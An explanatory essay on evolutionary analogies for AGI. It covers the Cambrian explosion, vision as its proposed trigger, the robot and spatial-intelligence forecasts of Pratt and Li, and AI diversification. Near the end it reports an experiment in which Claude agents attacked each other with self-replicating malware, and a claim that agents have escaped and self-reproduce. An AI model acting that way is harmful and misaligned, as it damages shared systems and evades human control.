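# Evolutionary analogies for artificial general intelligence: the Cambrian explosion and human cognitive evolution

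## What is being compared, and how an argument from analogy can be tested

Evolutionary analogies for artificial general intelligence use the history of life to draw conclusions about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can perform well across the full range of human cognitive tasks, including new ones. Evolution is so far the only process that has produced general intelligence without a designer, so people who build or forecast AI often look to it for design ideas, estimates of how hard the problem is, or clues about whether new abilities will arrive gradually or suddenly. The two episodes they cite most are the Cambrian explosion and the evolution of human cognition since our lineage separated from that of chimpanzees. In the Cambrian explosion, which began about 539 million years ago, most major animal groups appeared in the fossil record within a few tens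 of millions of years.

### Two kinds of search

Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, pass their variations on to offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. In the simplest case, if a share p of a population carries a variant, and carriers leave w offspring on average while the whole population averages w̄, the variant's share in the next generation is p × w / w̄. If a variant carried by 1% of a population gives its carriers 5% more offspring than everyone else, its share is about 1.05% after one generation and passes half after about 95. Mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, produce new variants regardless of what an organism needs, and chance eliminates many useful ones while they are still rare. Selection also can't favor a half-formed organ now because of a use that descendants might make of it in a million years.

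Gradient descent is the method that trains nearly all modern AI systems. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine its output for each input. Training uses a measure of error, the loss L. For each weight θ, the training program calculates the slope ∂L/∂θ, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. It then replaces θ with θ − η × ∂L/∂θ, where η is a small step size. It updates all the weights together and repeats the process on fresh batches of data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, the network learns to predict text or other data. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.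 Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions, turn the pretrained network into an assistant or an agent.

Natural selection and gradient descent both search by small local changes without planning ahead, but they differ a good deal in other ways. Gradient descent computes a direction of improvement for every weight at every step, whereas mutation is blind and selection acts only through births and deaths. Selection can act on any heritable trait, while gradient descent needs a loss with a usable slope. Evolution works on a population of competing variants, and an ordinary training run improves a single network. Engineers choose the loss and the data, but nobody chooses fitness, which depends on the surroundings and shifts as other organisms evolve. Selection changes genomes, which guide the growth of a brain that then does its own learning, while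 gradient descent directly changes the weights that hold the network's knowledge. We therefore can't infer the speed or efficiency of one search from that of the other without further argument.

### The timeline

| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Oldest widely accepted fossil evidence of life | 3.5 billion years ago |
| Origin of animals, as estimated from genes | 800–700 million years ago |
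| Start of the Ediacaran period | 635 million years ago |
| Oldest animal fossils | 574 million years ago |
| Oldest firm traces of mobile animals with a left and a right side | 560 million years ago |
| Start of the Cambrian period | 539 million years ago |
| Oldest trilobites | 521 million years ago |
| Cambrian explosion essentially over | 509 million years ago |
| Oldest undisputed primates | 56 million years ago |
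| Human and chimpanzee lineages separate | 7–6 million years ago |
| Oldest fossils of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago |
| Writing | a little over 5,000 years ago |

The dates cluster towards the present. Animals enter the fossil record after roughly five-sixths of the history of life, and the human lineage has been separate for only about the last 0.2% of it. Some of this clustering may reflect real acceleration, but the choice of rows also contributes, because humans chose them as milestones on the way to our own species. A list of milestones in the evolution of beetles would be different.

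### What exploded, and for how long

*Cambrian Explosion*, an encyclopedia chapter by Mángano and Buatois (2020), uses the term to mean the event in which the vast majority of animal phyla, about 30 body plans, first appear in the fossil record. A phylum is one of the top-level groups of animals, such as the molluscs or the arthropods. A phylum may have originated before it first appears in the record. "The explosion" also covers several changes that did not happen together.

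Skeletons are the most conspicuous part of the Cambrian explosion. Several lineages independently began to build shells and other hard parts from several different minerals, and these fossilise far more readily than soft tissue. Mángano and Buatois think the skeletons were most likely a by-product of a wider diversification of bodies and tissues. If "explosion" means a burst of large skeletal fossils that clearly belong to modern phyla, it lasted about 12 million years, from 521 to 509 million years ago. *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian and the origins of the crown group phyla*, a study of the order in which the animals appeared, describes diversity in the earliest Cambrian rocks as rather sparse and dominated by tubes of uncertain classification.

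Body plans also multiplied. Biologists distinguish diversity, the number of species, from disparity, how much body plans differ within a group. Ten thousand species of beetle add much diversity but little disparity. Burrows and trails provide a measure independent of body fossils, since soft animals leave them too. According to Mángano and Buatois, the variety and disparity of these traces rose more in the first stage of the Cambrian than at any other time in geological history, about 20 million years before the sharp rise in body fossils. Animals were evidently behaving in many new ways on and in the seabed well before they left many body fossils. By about 509 million years ago, every living phylum with hard parts had appeared except the bryozoans, or moss animals. Nield (2026), in *Extraordinary Fossils Solve a 500-Million-Year Evolution Mystery*, reported on early bryozoan fossils from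 roughly that age, which narrows even that gap.

The third change was ecological. Microbial mats sealed much of the Ediacaran seafloor, and most large organisms lived attached to the mats, grazed on them or mined beneath them. Holes in the tubular fossil *Cloudina* suggest that predation existed, but it was limited. During the early Cambrian, burrowing animals broke up the mats and let air, food and other animals into the sediment. Small swimming animals ate plankton and produced faecal pellets that sank and fed life on the seafloor, and active hunters appeared. By the end of the early Cambrian, marine food webs had the basic organisation they have today.

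All this took about 30 million years from the start of the Cambrian, and diversity did not rise smoothly. *The two phases of the Cambrian Explosion* (Zhuravlev and Wood, 2018) counts 430 skeletal species from Siberia in the large group that includes molluscs and brachiopods. Of these, 354 probably belonged to early side branches outside the modern groups. They appeared about 542 million years ago, diversified, and then collapsed in an extinction about 513 million years ago from which they never recovered. The other 76, which Zhuravlev and Wood assign to the modern groups, appeared about 537 million years ago, spread from about 522 million years ago and suffered few losses. *The evolutionary dynamics of the early Palaeozoic marine biodiversity accumulation*, a statistical study of marine genera, likewise finds that origination and extinction rates were both much higher in the Cambrian than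 afterwards. People who use "Cambrian explosion" to mean abundance tend to leave out that the period was as much one of rapid replacement as of growth.

### A longer prelude

How suddenly animals themselves arose is a separate and long-disputed question. *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution* describes two schools. One takes the fossil record as fairly accurate, so that the main groups originated about when their fossils appear. The other relies on molecular clocks and infers a much deeper history.

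A molecular clock uses the genetic differences between living species to estimate when they diverged. If two species differ by d changes per DNA site, and each lineage accumulates changes at rate r, their last common ancestor lived about d / 2r ago. With d = 0.16 and r = 0.0001 per million years, that is 800 million years. The rate is hard to determine because it varies between lineages and over time, and researchers have to calibrate it against fossils whose identity is sometimes disputed. Early estimates placed the origin of animals around a billion years ago. Mángano and Buatois report that newer methods have brought the usual figure down to about 750 million, which still leaves a gap of 150 to 200 million years before the first fossils. According to Oxford University (2023), either the clocks overestimate, or early animals were too soft and fragile to leave fossils in rocks that did preserve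 microbes.

An Oxford-led study, announced by the university in September 2026 and published in *Science Advances* on 2 October, argues that animals originated between 800 and 700 million years ago, up to 200 million years before the oldest known animal fossils. According to Live Science's *Animals may have evolved 200 million years earlier than previously thought*, the researchers hold that a lack of animal fossils in exceptionally well-preserved ancient rocks does not show that animals were absent. Oxford University's *New study suggests animals may have evolved vastly earlier than fossil evidence* (2026) reports that the result challenges key assumptions behind earlier dating. However, the result comes from modelling, and no one has found an undisputed animal fossil of that age. The range is also close to earlier estimates from the better molecular clocks, and the study mainly weakens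 the best argument against them.

Other work has added fossils from the later part of the prelude. In September 2026, McIlroy's *Edrathina obditchia* described a large soft-bodied animal from Newfoundland, about 551 million years old, with a broad anchoring disc and at least six stiff, feathery limbs. McIlroy interprets it as a stem-group ctenophore, an extinct relative of the comb jellies that branched off before the last common ancestor of the living ones. Oxford University's *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals* (2026) reports over 700 specimens from a site in southwest China, between 554 and 539 million years old, including relatives of starfish and acorn worms. Those animals belong to the sister branch of the chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, so chordates must already have existed too. The Chinese fossils survive as thin films of carbon,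 a kind of preservation that is common at the best-known Cambrian sites but rare in older rocks. This makes it more plausible that similar communities lived elsewhere without leaving fossils. Han (2026), in *Dawn of segmented bilaterians unveiled by soft-bodied fossils in microbial pseudomorphs*, draws a similar conclusion from segmented animals in the lowest Cambrian rocks of South China: most of their unambiguous body fossils come from much later, probably because the earlier ones seldom fossilised.

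The most relevant result for arguments about intelligence may concern rates of evolution. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* groups animal traits by function and estimates how quickly each group evolved. The rate for nervous-system traits rose in the middle Ediacaran and peaked in the late Ediacaran. The rate for locomotion traits peaked later, around the start of the Cambrian. If these estimates are right, both kinds of traits evolved fastest before most of the well-known Cambrian fossils formed.

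There was still a burst in the Cambrian. Ross Anderson, a co-author of the study of the Chinese site, told CNN (2026) that he still considers the period "quite unique", even though the boom began earlier than previously thought. An analogy now has poor biological support if it requires complex animals to have appeared from almost nothing, but much better support if it requires only a burst of new forms and ways of life after a long, mostly invisible build-up. Researchers have not settled why the burst happened when it did, and vision is only one of the proposed triggers.

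### Three uses of an evolutionary analogy

People put this history to three different uses, and each needs the resemblance between evolution and AI to hold in a different place.

Some people treat evolution as a recipe for building AGI. They propose to give machines eyes or bodies, to breed programs in competing populations, or to add abilities in the order animals acquired them. Such a recipe works only if the feature it copies caused intelligence, rather than merely accompanying it, and would have the same effect in a machine.

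Others take evolution as evidence of how hard AGI is to build. If a blind process produced general intelligence, perhaps engineers can too, and perhaps the computation that evolution used is a rough upper limit on what they would need. This argument requires much less similarity between evolution and engineering, because engineers don't have to copy anything evolution did. But it is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds that produced observers can be observed. Intelligence must have evolved on any planet where somebody asks how hard it was to evolve, however unlikely that was.

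The last use of the analogy is to forecast how quickly AI will gain new abilities. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and on this view AI may go through a similarly abrupt period of progress. The analogy supports this forecast only if whatever set the pace for humans, whether larger brains, culture or a change in what selection favoured, also sets the pace in AI.

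An analogy can serve one of these purposes well and fail at another. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. They were only partly useful as a guide to designing aircraft, because curved wings worked for aeroplanes but flapping mostly did not. Nobody could have worked out from birds whether powered flight would come in 1850 or 1950.

### How to test one

The philosopher Mary Hesse gave the standard tool for testing an analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), which divides it into three parts. The positive analogy consists of the properties that two things share, the negative analogy of the properties known to differ, and the neutral analogy of the properties not yet known to be shared or different. Her example was the theory that treats gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. Motion and collision belong to the positive analogy, colour belongs to the negative, and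 the other properties were once neutral. Scientists use analogies because the neutral part suggests new predictions, but an analogy alone can't prove those predictions because nobody yet knows whether the two things share the neutral properties.

Hesse added that the shared properties must be causally connected to the one the argument infers, and that the negative analogy must not include anything essential to that connection. Natural selection and gradient descent both improve things by small local steps, which is part of the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the fact that gradient descent computes its direction, towards a target people chose. When people first drew the comparison, the neutral analogy included whether long, steady improvement in a trained system would at some point give way to a sudden gain in general ability. Anyone who argues from the human case that it will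 must show that the known differences do not affect whatever made the human case sudden.

It also helps to ask at which level a comparison holds. The outer process is the search that produces a learner, which is evolution in biology and either training or the wider work of AI researchers in AI. The inner process is the learning or reasoning that the learner then does. The third level is the effects, such as a species spreading over the planet or an economy growing faster. Evidence about one level is a poor guide to another. A small change in a brain can have enormous effects, so an abrupt change in the effects does not show that the brain changed abruptly. Which processes correspond is also open to dispute. If evolution corresponds to a training run, then what a person learns in a lifetime corresponds to what a model works out while in use. But if evolution corresponds to researchers trying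 out designs, a lifetime's learning corresponds to the training run. These two pairings lead to very different expectations about where sudden gains could come from.

All this comes down to four questions for any evolutionary argument about AI:

1. What is matched with what? "Evolution" might mean natural selection, a genome, a lineage or the whole history of life, and "AI" might mean one model, a training run or an industry.
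2. Is the biology sound? Popular versions of the Cambrian story often run decades behind the fossils.
3. Does the mechanism carry over? Something in the machine case has to do the causal work that the argument credits to biology, at the same level.
4. Has any prediction been checked? Many of these arguments date from before large language models, and the systems built since then have put some of them to the test.

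## Vision as the trigger of the Cambrian explosion, and as a missing piece of AI

Eyesight is one of many proposed causes of the Cambrian explosion, and several AI researchers have drawn lessons from this idea. The zoologist Andrew Parker argued for it in his 2003 book *In the Blink of an Eye*. In 2015 Gill Pratt, who had been running a robotics contest for the US military research agency DARPA, used it to introduce his forecast that a burst of new robots was coming. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who helped create the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, has used it since 2024 to argue that AI's next step is to understand three-dimensional space.

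### The light switch hypothesis

Parker calls his proposal the light switch. In *You can see it in their eyes*, Parker explains that before about 540 million years ago, some animals had simple light receptors but none could form an image, so none could find or recognise another animal by sight. Then a trilobite, a distant relative of spiders and shrimps, evolved image-forming eyes. Trilobites soon began to swim, evolved strong grasping limbs and mouthparts, and became the first predators to hunt by sight. Soft-bodied animals were now easy to find. Animals with shells, spines, warning colours or faster bodies survived more often, and as prey became harder to catch, selection favoured better-equipped predators. Because every animal in view faced the same danger, many lineages changed at once. Parker thinks nearly all the major groups evolved hard parts within five million years.

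An eye is useless without nerves to interpret its signals, so the argument also involves brains. Animals can find a suitable patch of light or shade with very crude vision. To chase or flee from another animal, they must separate it from the background, identify it and classify it, according to *The Evolution of Visual Roles* (Nilsson, 2022). Better eyes would therefore have favoured larger brains. Parker set out to explain only the outer parts of animals. According to *The Cambrian explosion and eye evolution solved at one stroke* (Korthof, 2003), he holds that the internal body plans of all the phyla already existed.

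The hypothesis also requires eyes to evolve quickly. For this Parker relied on a 1994 calculation by Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, who modelled a flat patch of light-sensitive cells turning into an eye with a lens. They divided the change into 1,829 steps of 1% each, which is equivalent to making a single measurement about 80 million times larger (1.01^1829 ≈ 80 million). They then assumed selection so weak that a measurement changes by only 0.005% per generation. At that rate the whole sequence takes about 364,000 generations (1.00005^364,000 ≈ 80 million), or less than half a million years for a species with one generation a year. Korthof points out that the calculation covers the optics of the eye but leaves out the genetics. It also makes it harder to explain why animals had light-sensitive cells for some 100 million years before the Cambrian but apparently did not evolve such eyes.

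### Pratt's forecast for robots

Pratt (2015), in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, describes the evolution of vision as one of the most provocative explanations of the Cambrian explosion and predicts a similar burst in the variety and usefulness of robots. Schmoller lists the eight technical trends behind the forecast:

- exponential growth in computing performance
- better tools for electromechanical design and computer-controlled manufacturing
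- better storage of electrical energy
- more power-efficient electronics
- exponential growth in local wireless communication
- exponential growth in the scale and performance of the internet
- exponential growth in worldwide data storage
- exponential growth in the world's total computing power

Pratt expected the explosion itself to come from two newer technologies that could exploit these trends, cloud robotics and deep learning. In cloud robotics, a term James Kuffner coined in 2010, every robot learns from the experiences of all robots. Pratt's version had four parts. A robot could search a huge store of past experiences for one that matched its situation, instead of following rules that programmers had written for that situation. It could also share its own experiences at high speed, learn from "imagination" by practising in simulation, and learn from people. In a passage that Kling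 quotes in *a robot cambrian explosion*, Pratt says people communicate at about 10 bits per second and computers at over a billion, roughly 100 million times faster. A new robot could also start adding to common knowledge almost at once, whereas people need decades of learning before they can add much.

In Pratt's account, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, would turn this store of experience into general skill. A network trained on millions of cases can often handle an unfamiliar one, while a robot that only looks up past cases gets stuck. Pratt described a virtuous cycle in which more capable robots would be put to more uses, more robots at work would record more experience, and the networks trained on that experience would improve again.

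One objection is that robots might keep improving at narrow tasks without becoming general, just as chess programs beat the best human players but can't play noughts and crosses. In extracts in Afflictor's *Is A Cambrian Explosion Coming For Robotics?*, Pratt replied that chess programs have the rules built in, while deep learning uses general methods with little built-in knowledge of any one domain. He added that deep learning's progress had surprised even experts. He gave no date, writing that "the timing of tipping points is hard to predict" (quoted in Hsu's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*).

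Pratt's argument depends very little on Parker's hypothesis, and his forecast would be no weaker if smell or oxygen, rather than vision, had caused the Cambrian explosion. Pratt noted, citing Li, that the new technologies had recently given robots vision as well, but the cycle he describes depends on shared experience, and Cambrian animals couldn't pass on what they had learned.

### Li's case for spatial intelligence

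Li relies much more on the biology. She told the story in a 2024 TED talk and again the next year in an engineering magazine. Li (2025), in *The Next Frontier in AI*, describes the sea of 540 million years ago as completely dark to its inhabitants until trilobites appeared, "the first organisms with the ability to sense light". Sight is thought to have brought about the Cambrian explosion over the next 10 to 15 million years. Once sight was widespread, nervous systems began to evolve, and animals made sense of the world around them and then began to manipulate it, which led to intelligence.

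Li sees computer vision following the same path. Programs learned to name the objects in a photograph, then to describe the scene in a sentence, and then to generate pictures from a description. They lack the ability to act on what they see, which she calls spatial intelligence. In her example, a computer can report that a glass is on a table, but a person also immediately understands the glass's shape, its position and its relation to the table and a cat, and wants to stop the glass from tipping over.

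Li put the biological claim more carefully in *From Words to Worlds*, an essay published under the name drfeifei in November 2025. She included touch as well as light, and wrote that many scientists have "conjectured" that a loop of perception and action drove the evolution of intelligence. As evidence for her claim about AI, she wrote that the best models that handled both images and text rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at mentally rotating an object. They also couldn't navigate mazes, recognise shortcuts or predict basic physics, and AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds.

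Li's remedy is a world model, a system that represents an environment and predicts how it will change. She says it must generate worlds that stay consistent in geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input, such as images, depth maps, text and gestures, and produce the next state of the world when given an action. Nobody yet has a training task for this as simple as predicting the next word. Most current models cut images and video into one- or two-dimensional sequences, which Li thinks makes it needlessly hard to count the chairs in a short video or remember a room from an hour ago. Li has a commercial stake in the argument, since she co-founded World Labs in 2024 to build world models. The company's first model, Marble, generates three-dimensional environments that users can explore.

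### When animals began to see

Li's statement about trilobites is wrong by a wide margin. Bacteria and plants sense light, and nearly all light-sensing animals do so with opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins. Alvarez (2008), in *On the origins of arrestin and rhodopsin*, found opsin genes in cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish, corals and hydras, but not in sponges. Opsins are therefore older than the split between cnidarians and animals with a left and a right side. *The Origins of Novel Protein Interactions during Animal Opsin Evolution* also places their origin in the common ancestor of both groups. *Molecular palaeontology illuminates the evolution of ecdysozoan vision* uses a molecular clock to date the duplication of a visual opsin gene on the arthropod branch to between 615 and 587 million years ago, at least 66 million years before the oldest known trilobites.

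Light was useful to animals without eyes. Cnidarians fire stinging cells to catch prey, and *Light modulated cnidocyte discharge predates the origins of eyes in Cnidaria* (Picciani, Kerlin and colleagues, 2021) concludes that light influenced this firing before any cnidarian had an eye. Some box jellyfish now have eyes with lenses, which shows that good optics can evolve in an animal without a central brain. These lenses aren't evidence that eyes are ancient, because cnidarian eyes evolved independently of ours.

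Parker did not make Li's mistake, since his claim concerns eyes that form images, but his date for the first eye is a problem. According to Korthof, Parker put that eye, a trilobite's, between 544 and 543 million years ago. The oldest trilobite fossils are over 20 million years younger, and *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution* argues against a long hidden history before them. Parker dismissed earlier shells as soft bodies that hardened after death, but the Siberian species that Zhuravlev and Wood counted had skeletons long before the first trilobites. Something had probably been drilling into *Cloudina* even earlier. A reviewer for American Scientist (2003) objected that the explosion was, if anything, subsiding when trilobites first evolved. In Times Higher Education's *Testing times for tasty morsels* (2003), Euan Clarkson, who had studied trilobites for 45 years,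 found Parker's book enthralling but would not call the earliest trilobites predators, for lack of evidence.

Defenders of the hypothesis have two replies. They can restrict "explosion" to its late burst of large skeletal fossils, which does begin with the first trilobites. Or they can suppose that soft-bodied animals had eyes earlier and left no trace of them. The second reply is quite plausible, since the first trilobites already had good compound eyes, and *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* places the evolution of the vertebrate eye between 560 and 520 million years ago. But then vision would have improved over tens of millions of years instead of switching on, and Parker singled it out mainly because he thought that, unlike smell or touch, it arrived at one precise moment.

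A weaker version of the hypothesis fits the evidence better. Nilsson describes a slow progression from a single light sensor to a few crude pixels, which helped animals orient themselves, and then to resolution good enough to see other animals. Only that last stage made pursuit, escape and visual communication possible. Gradual improvement could therefore have had a fairly abrupt ecological effect on an arms race that had already begun. By the middle of the Cambrian at least one large predator, *Anomalocaris*, had acute vision, and a 2011 study that Korthof quotes infers considerable selective pressure on its prey. In *The Cambrian Explosion and the Origins of Embodied Cognition*, the philosopher Michael Trestman distinguishes causes that trigger a process from causes that fuel it while it runs. There is a good case that vision fuelled the Cambrian explosion, but a poor one that it triggered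 it. The Natural History Museum's *Eyes on the prize* calls the eye a likely "catalyst".

Li's later steps also have problems. Nervous systems began to evolve before sight became widespread. Jellyfish have nerves, and the estimated peak in the evolution of nervous-system traits came before any known fossil eye. Sight did not usually lead to intelligence either. By Parker's count, only six of 38 phyla have eyes, though those six contain over 95% of animal species. Trestman finds the combination of long-range senses, jointed limbs, active movement and the ability to handle objects in only three living lineages: arthropods, vertebrates and their relatives, and molluscs such as the octopus. He argues that an animal can't control such a body without some basic understanding of objects and space. His argument supports Li's link between action and spatial cognition, but it makes the body as important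 as the eye.

### Other proposed causes

In *Causes of the Cambrian Explosion*, Smith and Harper (2013) count at least thirty hypotheses from the preceding decade alone, including one that involves bursts of star formation in the Milky Way.

Oxygen has long been a leading candidate for the trigger of the Cambrian explosion. Large, active animals need plenty of it, and for most of Earth's history the sea held little. The palaeontologist Andrew Knoll believes that rising oxygen fuelled the explosion. This would explain why such animals did not evolve much earlier. It explains the variety of their bodies less well, because extra oxygen doesn't favour a shell over a fin.

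Other biologists point to the genes that lay out an embryo's body, since small changes in them can add segments or reshape limbs, but animals had these genes long before the Cambrian. Smith and Harper raise the same objection to the idea that the decisive step was a gut able to digest large pieces of food. Such a gut may have evolved about 650 million years ago, over 100 million years before its supposed effect. These innovations were necessary, but something closer in time must have triggered the explosion.

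Predation is closer in time to the Cambrian explosion, and it doesn't require eyes, because animals can also hunt by smell or touch. Biologists disagree about which sense first drove the arms race. *Phylostratigraphic profiles reveal a deep evolutionary history of the vertebrate head sensory systems* supports vision, based on the estimated ages of the genes active in each sense organ, but it covers only vertebrates.

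Smith and Harper themselves explain the Cambrian explosion as a cascade of causes. Early in the Cambrian, the sea rose over worn-down continents. The flooding greatly enlarged the area of shallow, sunlit seabed and washed calcium and phosphate into the water. Calcium made shells easier to build, and phosphate fed plankton. Burrowing, swimming and shell-building then each changed the conditions for other animals, which evolved further innovations in response. Predators and prey still drive each other's evolution in their account, but this is one of several feedback loops.

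Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed associative learning as a cause of the Cambrian explosion in *The evolution of associative learning* (2010). An animal that can connect a smell with food, or an action with its result, can adjust within its lifetime to conditions for which it has no inherited response. Learners could exploit new habitats, and selection could later favour genes that made the learned behaviour easier. Predators and prey that both learned would also push each other to change faster. Learning leaves no direct fossils, so its origin is hard to date. Jan Bielecki and colleagues complicated the question further in 2023 by training box jellyfish to avoid obstacles after a few collisions. Associative learning is much older than the Cambrian if jellyfish inherited this ability from an ancestor they share with other learning animals, and it doesn't need a central brain if they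 evolved it separately.

A June 2026 study attributes the slow pace of Ediacaran evolution to cloning and weak competition. Clones are nearly identical to their parent, so selection has little variation to act on, and where neighbours hardly compete, a slightly better body gives little advantage. On this view, an explanation of the Cambrian explosion must also account for why evolution was so slow before it.

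The fossils may not be enough to decide between these proposals. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* found that the evolution of developmental and reproductive traits sped up first, while that of feeding traits peaked around the start of the Cambrian. But most of the raised rates fit several hypotheses equally well. There is also a philosophical argument that we shouldn't expect a single explanation, even a complicated one like Smith and Harper's, because "Why did the Cambrian explosion happen?" combines several questions. Oxygen might best explain why it did not happen sooner, an arms race why many lineages grew armour at once, and developmental genes why the resulting bodies took the forms they did.

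This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the Cambrian explosion to identify what AI is missing. Someone who prefers Ginsburg and Jablonka's account to Parker's could argue just as well that learning was the decisive ingredient, and AI systems can already learn.

### Robots since 2015

Robots fell over constantly in the 2015 final of the DARPA contest run by Pratt, whom Toyota then hired to run a new research institute (Quartz, *The man that Toyota gave 1 billion*). Robots have since become far more athletic. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record, though Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) notes that it had a premapped course and a crew of handlers. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box*, reports that another covered 100 metres in 8.64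 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58.

Robots have also improved at housework, sometimes faster than specialists expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought useful home robots were 15 years away, published a set of household challenges for humanoid robots, including opening a door with a round knob and frying an egg. Robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But completing a chosen task doesn't show that a robot can work reliably in a stranger's home. According to Robohub's October 2026 summary of Fung's article, no robot system can yet handle the whole laundry process reliably. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told eNCA (2026) that most humanoids on show either have a human operator or follow "very specific paths and chores". The home robot Neo, which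 the company 1X launched in October 2025, relied on a person off to the side to steer it.

Pratt was right about the source of the progress. In an April 2026 interview that Smartotics (2026) summarises, he credits AI more than better hardware, especially the ability to teach robots by demonstration instead of by code. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* likewise attributes the scarcity of general-purpose robots to missing physical intuition, not to hardware.

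Pratt's virtuous cycle has been slower to start. Google tested a small version in 2016, described in *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience*. Several robots practised reaching for a target or opening a door, each with its own copy of a neural network that estimated how good each possible action was. The researchers added random noise to the robots' choices so that they would try slightly different movements, and a central server used all their results to improve the network. So sharing works among similar robots on one task. To run the cycle across the economy, companies need many robots already doing varied, useful work, and robots that aren't yet reliable don't get that work. Experience also transfers imperfectly between machines with different arms and cameras. Language models avoided the data problem because people had already written the text, but there was no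 comparable record of how people use their hands. Pratt now warns of a data bottleneck and of a "humanoid hype bubble". His forecast has come partly true for what robots can do in demonstrations, but much less so for the range of jobs they do.

### Are models still bad at space?

Li's list of failures fairly described many models in November 2025, with some exceptions. She wrote that AI "cannot effectively drive our cars" when driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind had shown Genie 3, a world model that kept an explorable scene consistent for a few minutes.

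The evidence on distances and layouts supported Li. *Thinking in Space* (Jihan Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces, such as how far apart two objects were. People scored about 79% and the best model about 45%. Prompting the models to reason step by step in words did not help, but having them map the room first improved their judgements of distance. This supports Li's view that some spatial problems need a spatial representation.

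More recent results suggest that the weakness lasted into 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the best model's accuracy at reading analogue clocks as 50.1%, against 90.1% for people. Reading a clock means judging the angles and lengths of its hands, which is close to what Li had in mind. But several major models came out later in the year, so the figure may not reflect the gap in December 2026. On robotics, Robohub reported in November 2026 that a new report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, lists embodied AI as a grand challenge. Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge charts the way forward for domestic robotics* describes a harder test, a simulation of 1,000 household tasks, with the eventual aim of a single robot that can do them all. The organisers chose only 50 of these tasks for their 2025 competition.

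### Whether AGI needs perception first

If perception came first in animals, evolution had no alternative, because before animals could perceive and act there was nobody to learn from. A language model learns from the writing of people who have seen and handled things, so it can pick up much of their spatial knowledge second-hand. AI has gained some abilities in nearly the reverse order. The Stanford HAI report that gives the clock result also records a gold-medal score by Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Li calls spatial intelligence the scaffolding of human cognition, even on the most abstract topics. Whether or not that is true of humans, machines evidently did not need human-level sight to do advanced mathematics.

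Li could reply that the models depend on what people have perceived and described, so they will fall short wherever people have never put their knowledge into words. Few people have written down how hard to grip a wet plate, for example. This argument is strong for robotics, where the shortage of robot data supports it, but weaker for intelligence in general. People blind from birth learn to reason about space through touch, hearing and movement, although their brains evolved in ancestors who could see.

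AGI must by definition include spatial ability, because the full range of human cognitive tasks includes finding shortcuts and imagining an object from behind. This argument doesn't depend on the Cambrian analogy, and it doesn't settle whether the ability will come from world models, from robots' own experience, or from further training on ordinary images and video. Researchers could directly test Li's stronger claim, that spatial understanding underlies the rest of intelligence. They could train one model partly on simulated worlds and another on text alone, with the same total computation, and see whether the first was also better at mathematics, planning and other tasks with no obvious connection to space.

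## Whether the spread of AI models resembles the Cambrian diversification

Some writers have applied the term "second Cambrian explosion" to robots, and others apply it to AI models, which now number in the millions.

### Who uses the label

La Máquina de Von Neumann's Spanish commentary *La nueva explosión cámbrica de Kevin Kelly* (2026) links the Cambrian analogy to Kevin Kelly, who helped found *Wired*. Kelly has long argued, for example in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), that human minds occupy a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026), he expects people to fill more of that space soon by building "thousands of new kinds of minds", some for mathematical proofs and others for running robots, writing stories or managing the climate.

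Most of this variety is still to come. Kelly (2026) writes in *Most Improbable Agent of You* that today's best AIs are all transformers, a single type of neural network, and that AI is probably as centralised as it will ever be, because few organisations can afford the largest models. Kelly thinks the cost of a given ability halves every six or seven months, so an individual could afford to train a model like today's best from scratch within about a decade. At that rate, cost would halve 17 to 20 times in ten years, reducing a $100 million training run to between about $100 and $700. The result could be "8 billion slightly different AIs", though the giant shared models will also deliver "abundant sameness" (Kelly, 2026, *New Units of Knowledge*).

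David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, argues in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026) that AI agents will evolve by "competitive predation", as animals did, unless people give them clear incentives to keep one another in check. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave three Claude agents access to the same software project, with incompatible instructions and no warning about the others. Each treated the others as obstructing it on purpose, and they attacked one another with self-replicating malware.

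That was a conflict, but an evolutionary arms race also needs inheritance. Cambrian prey with better shells left more offspring with better shells, whereas nobody bred the winners of Anthropic's experiment. Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026) makes a related point in reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who has argued that natural selection favours AI over humans. It argues that as long as people plan which AIs to build and keep, even ruthless market competition may not favour selfish ones. It accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. Brin says some agents have already escaped and begun reproducing this way. His analogy would be much stronger if such agents kept reproducing for many generations and passed on differences that helped them spread.

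### Double descent

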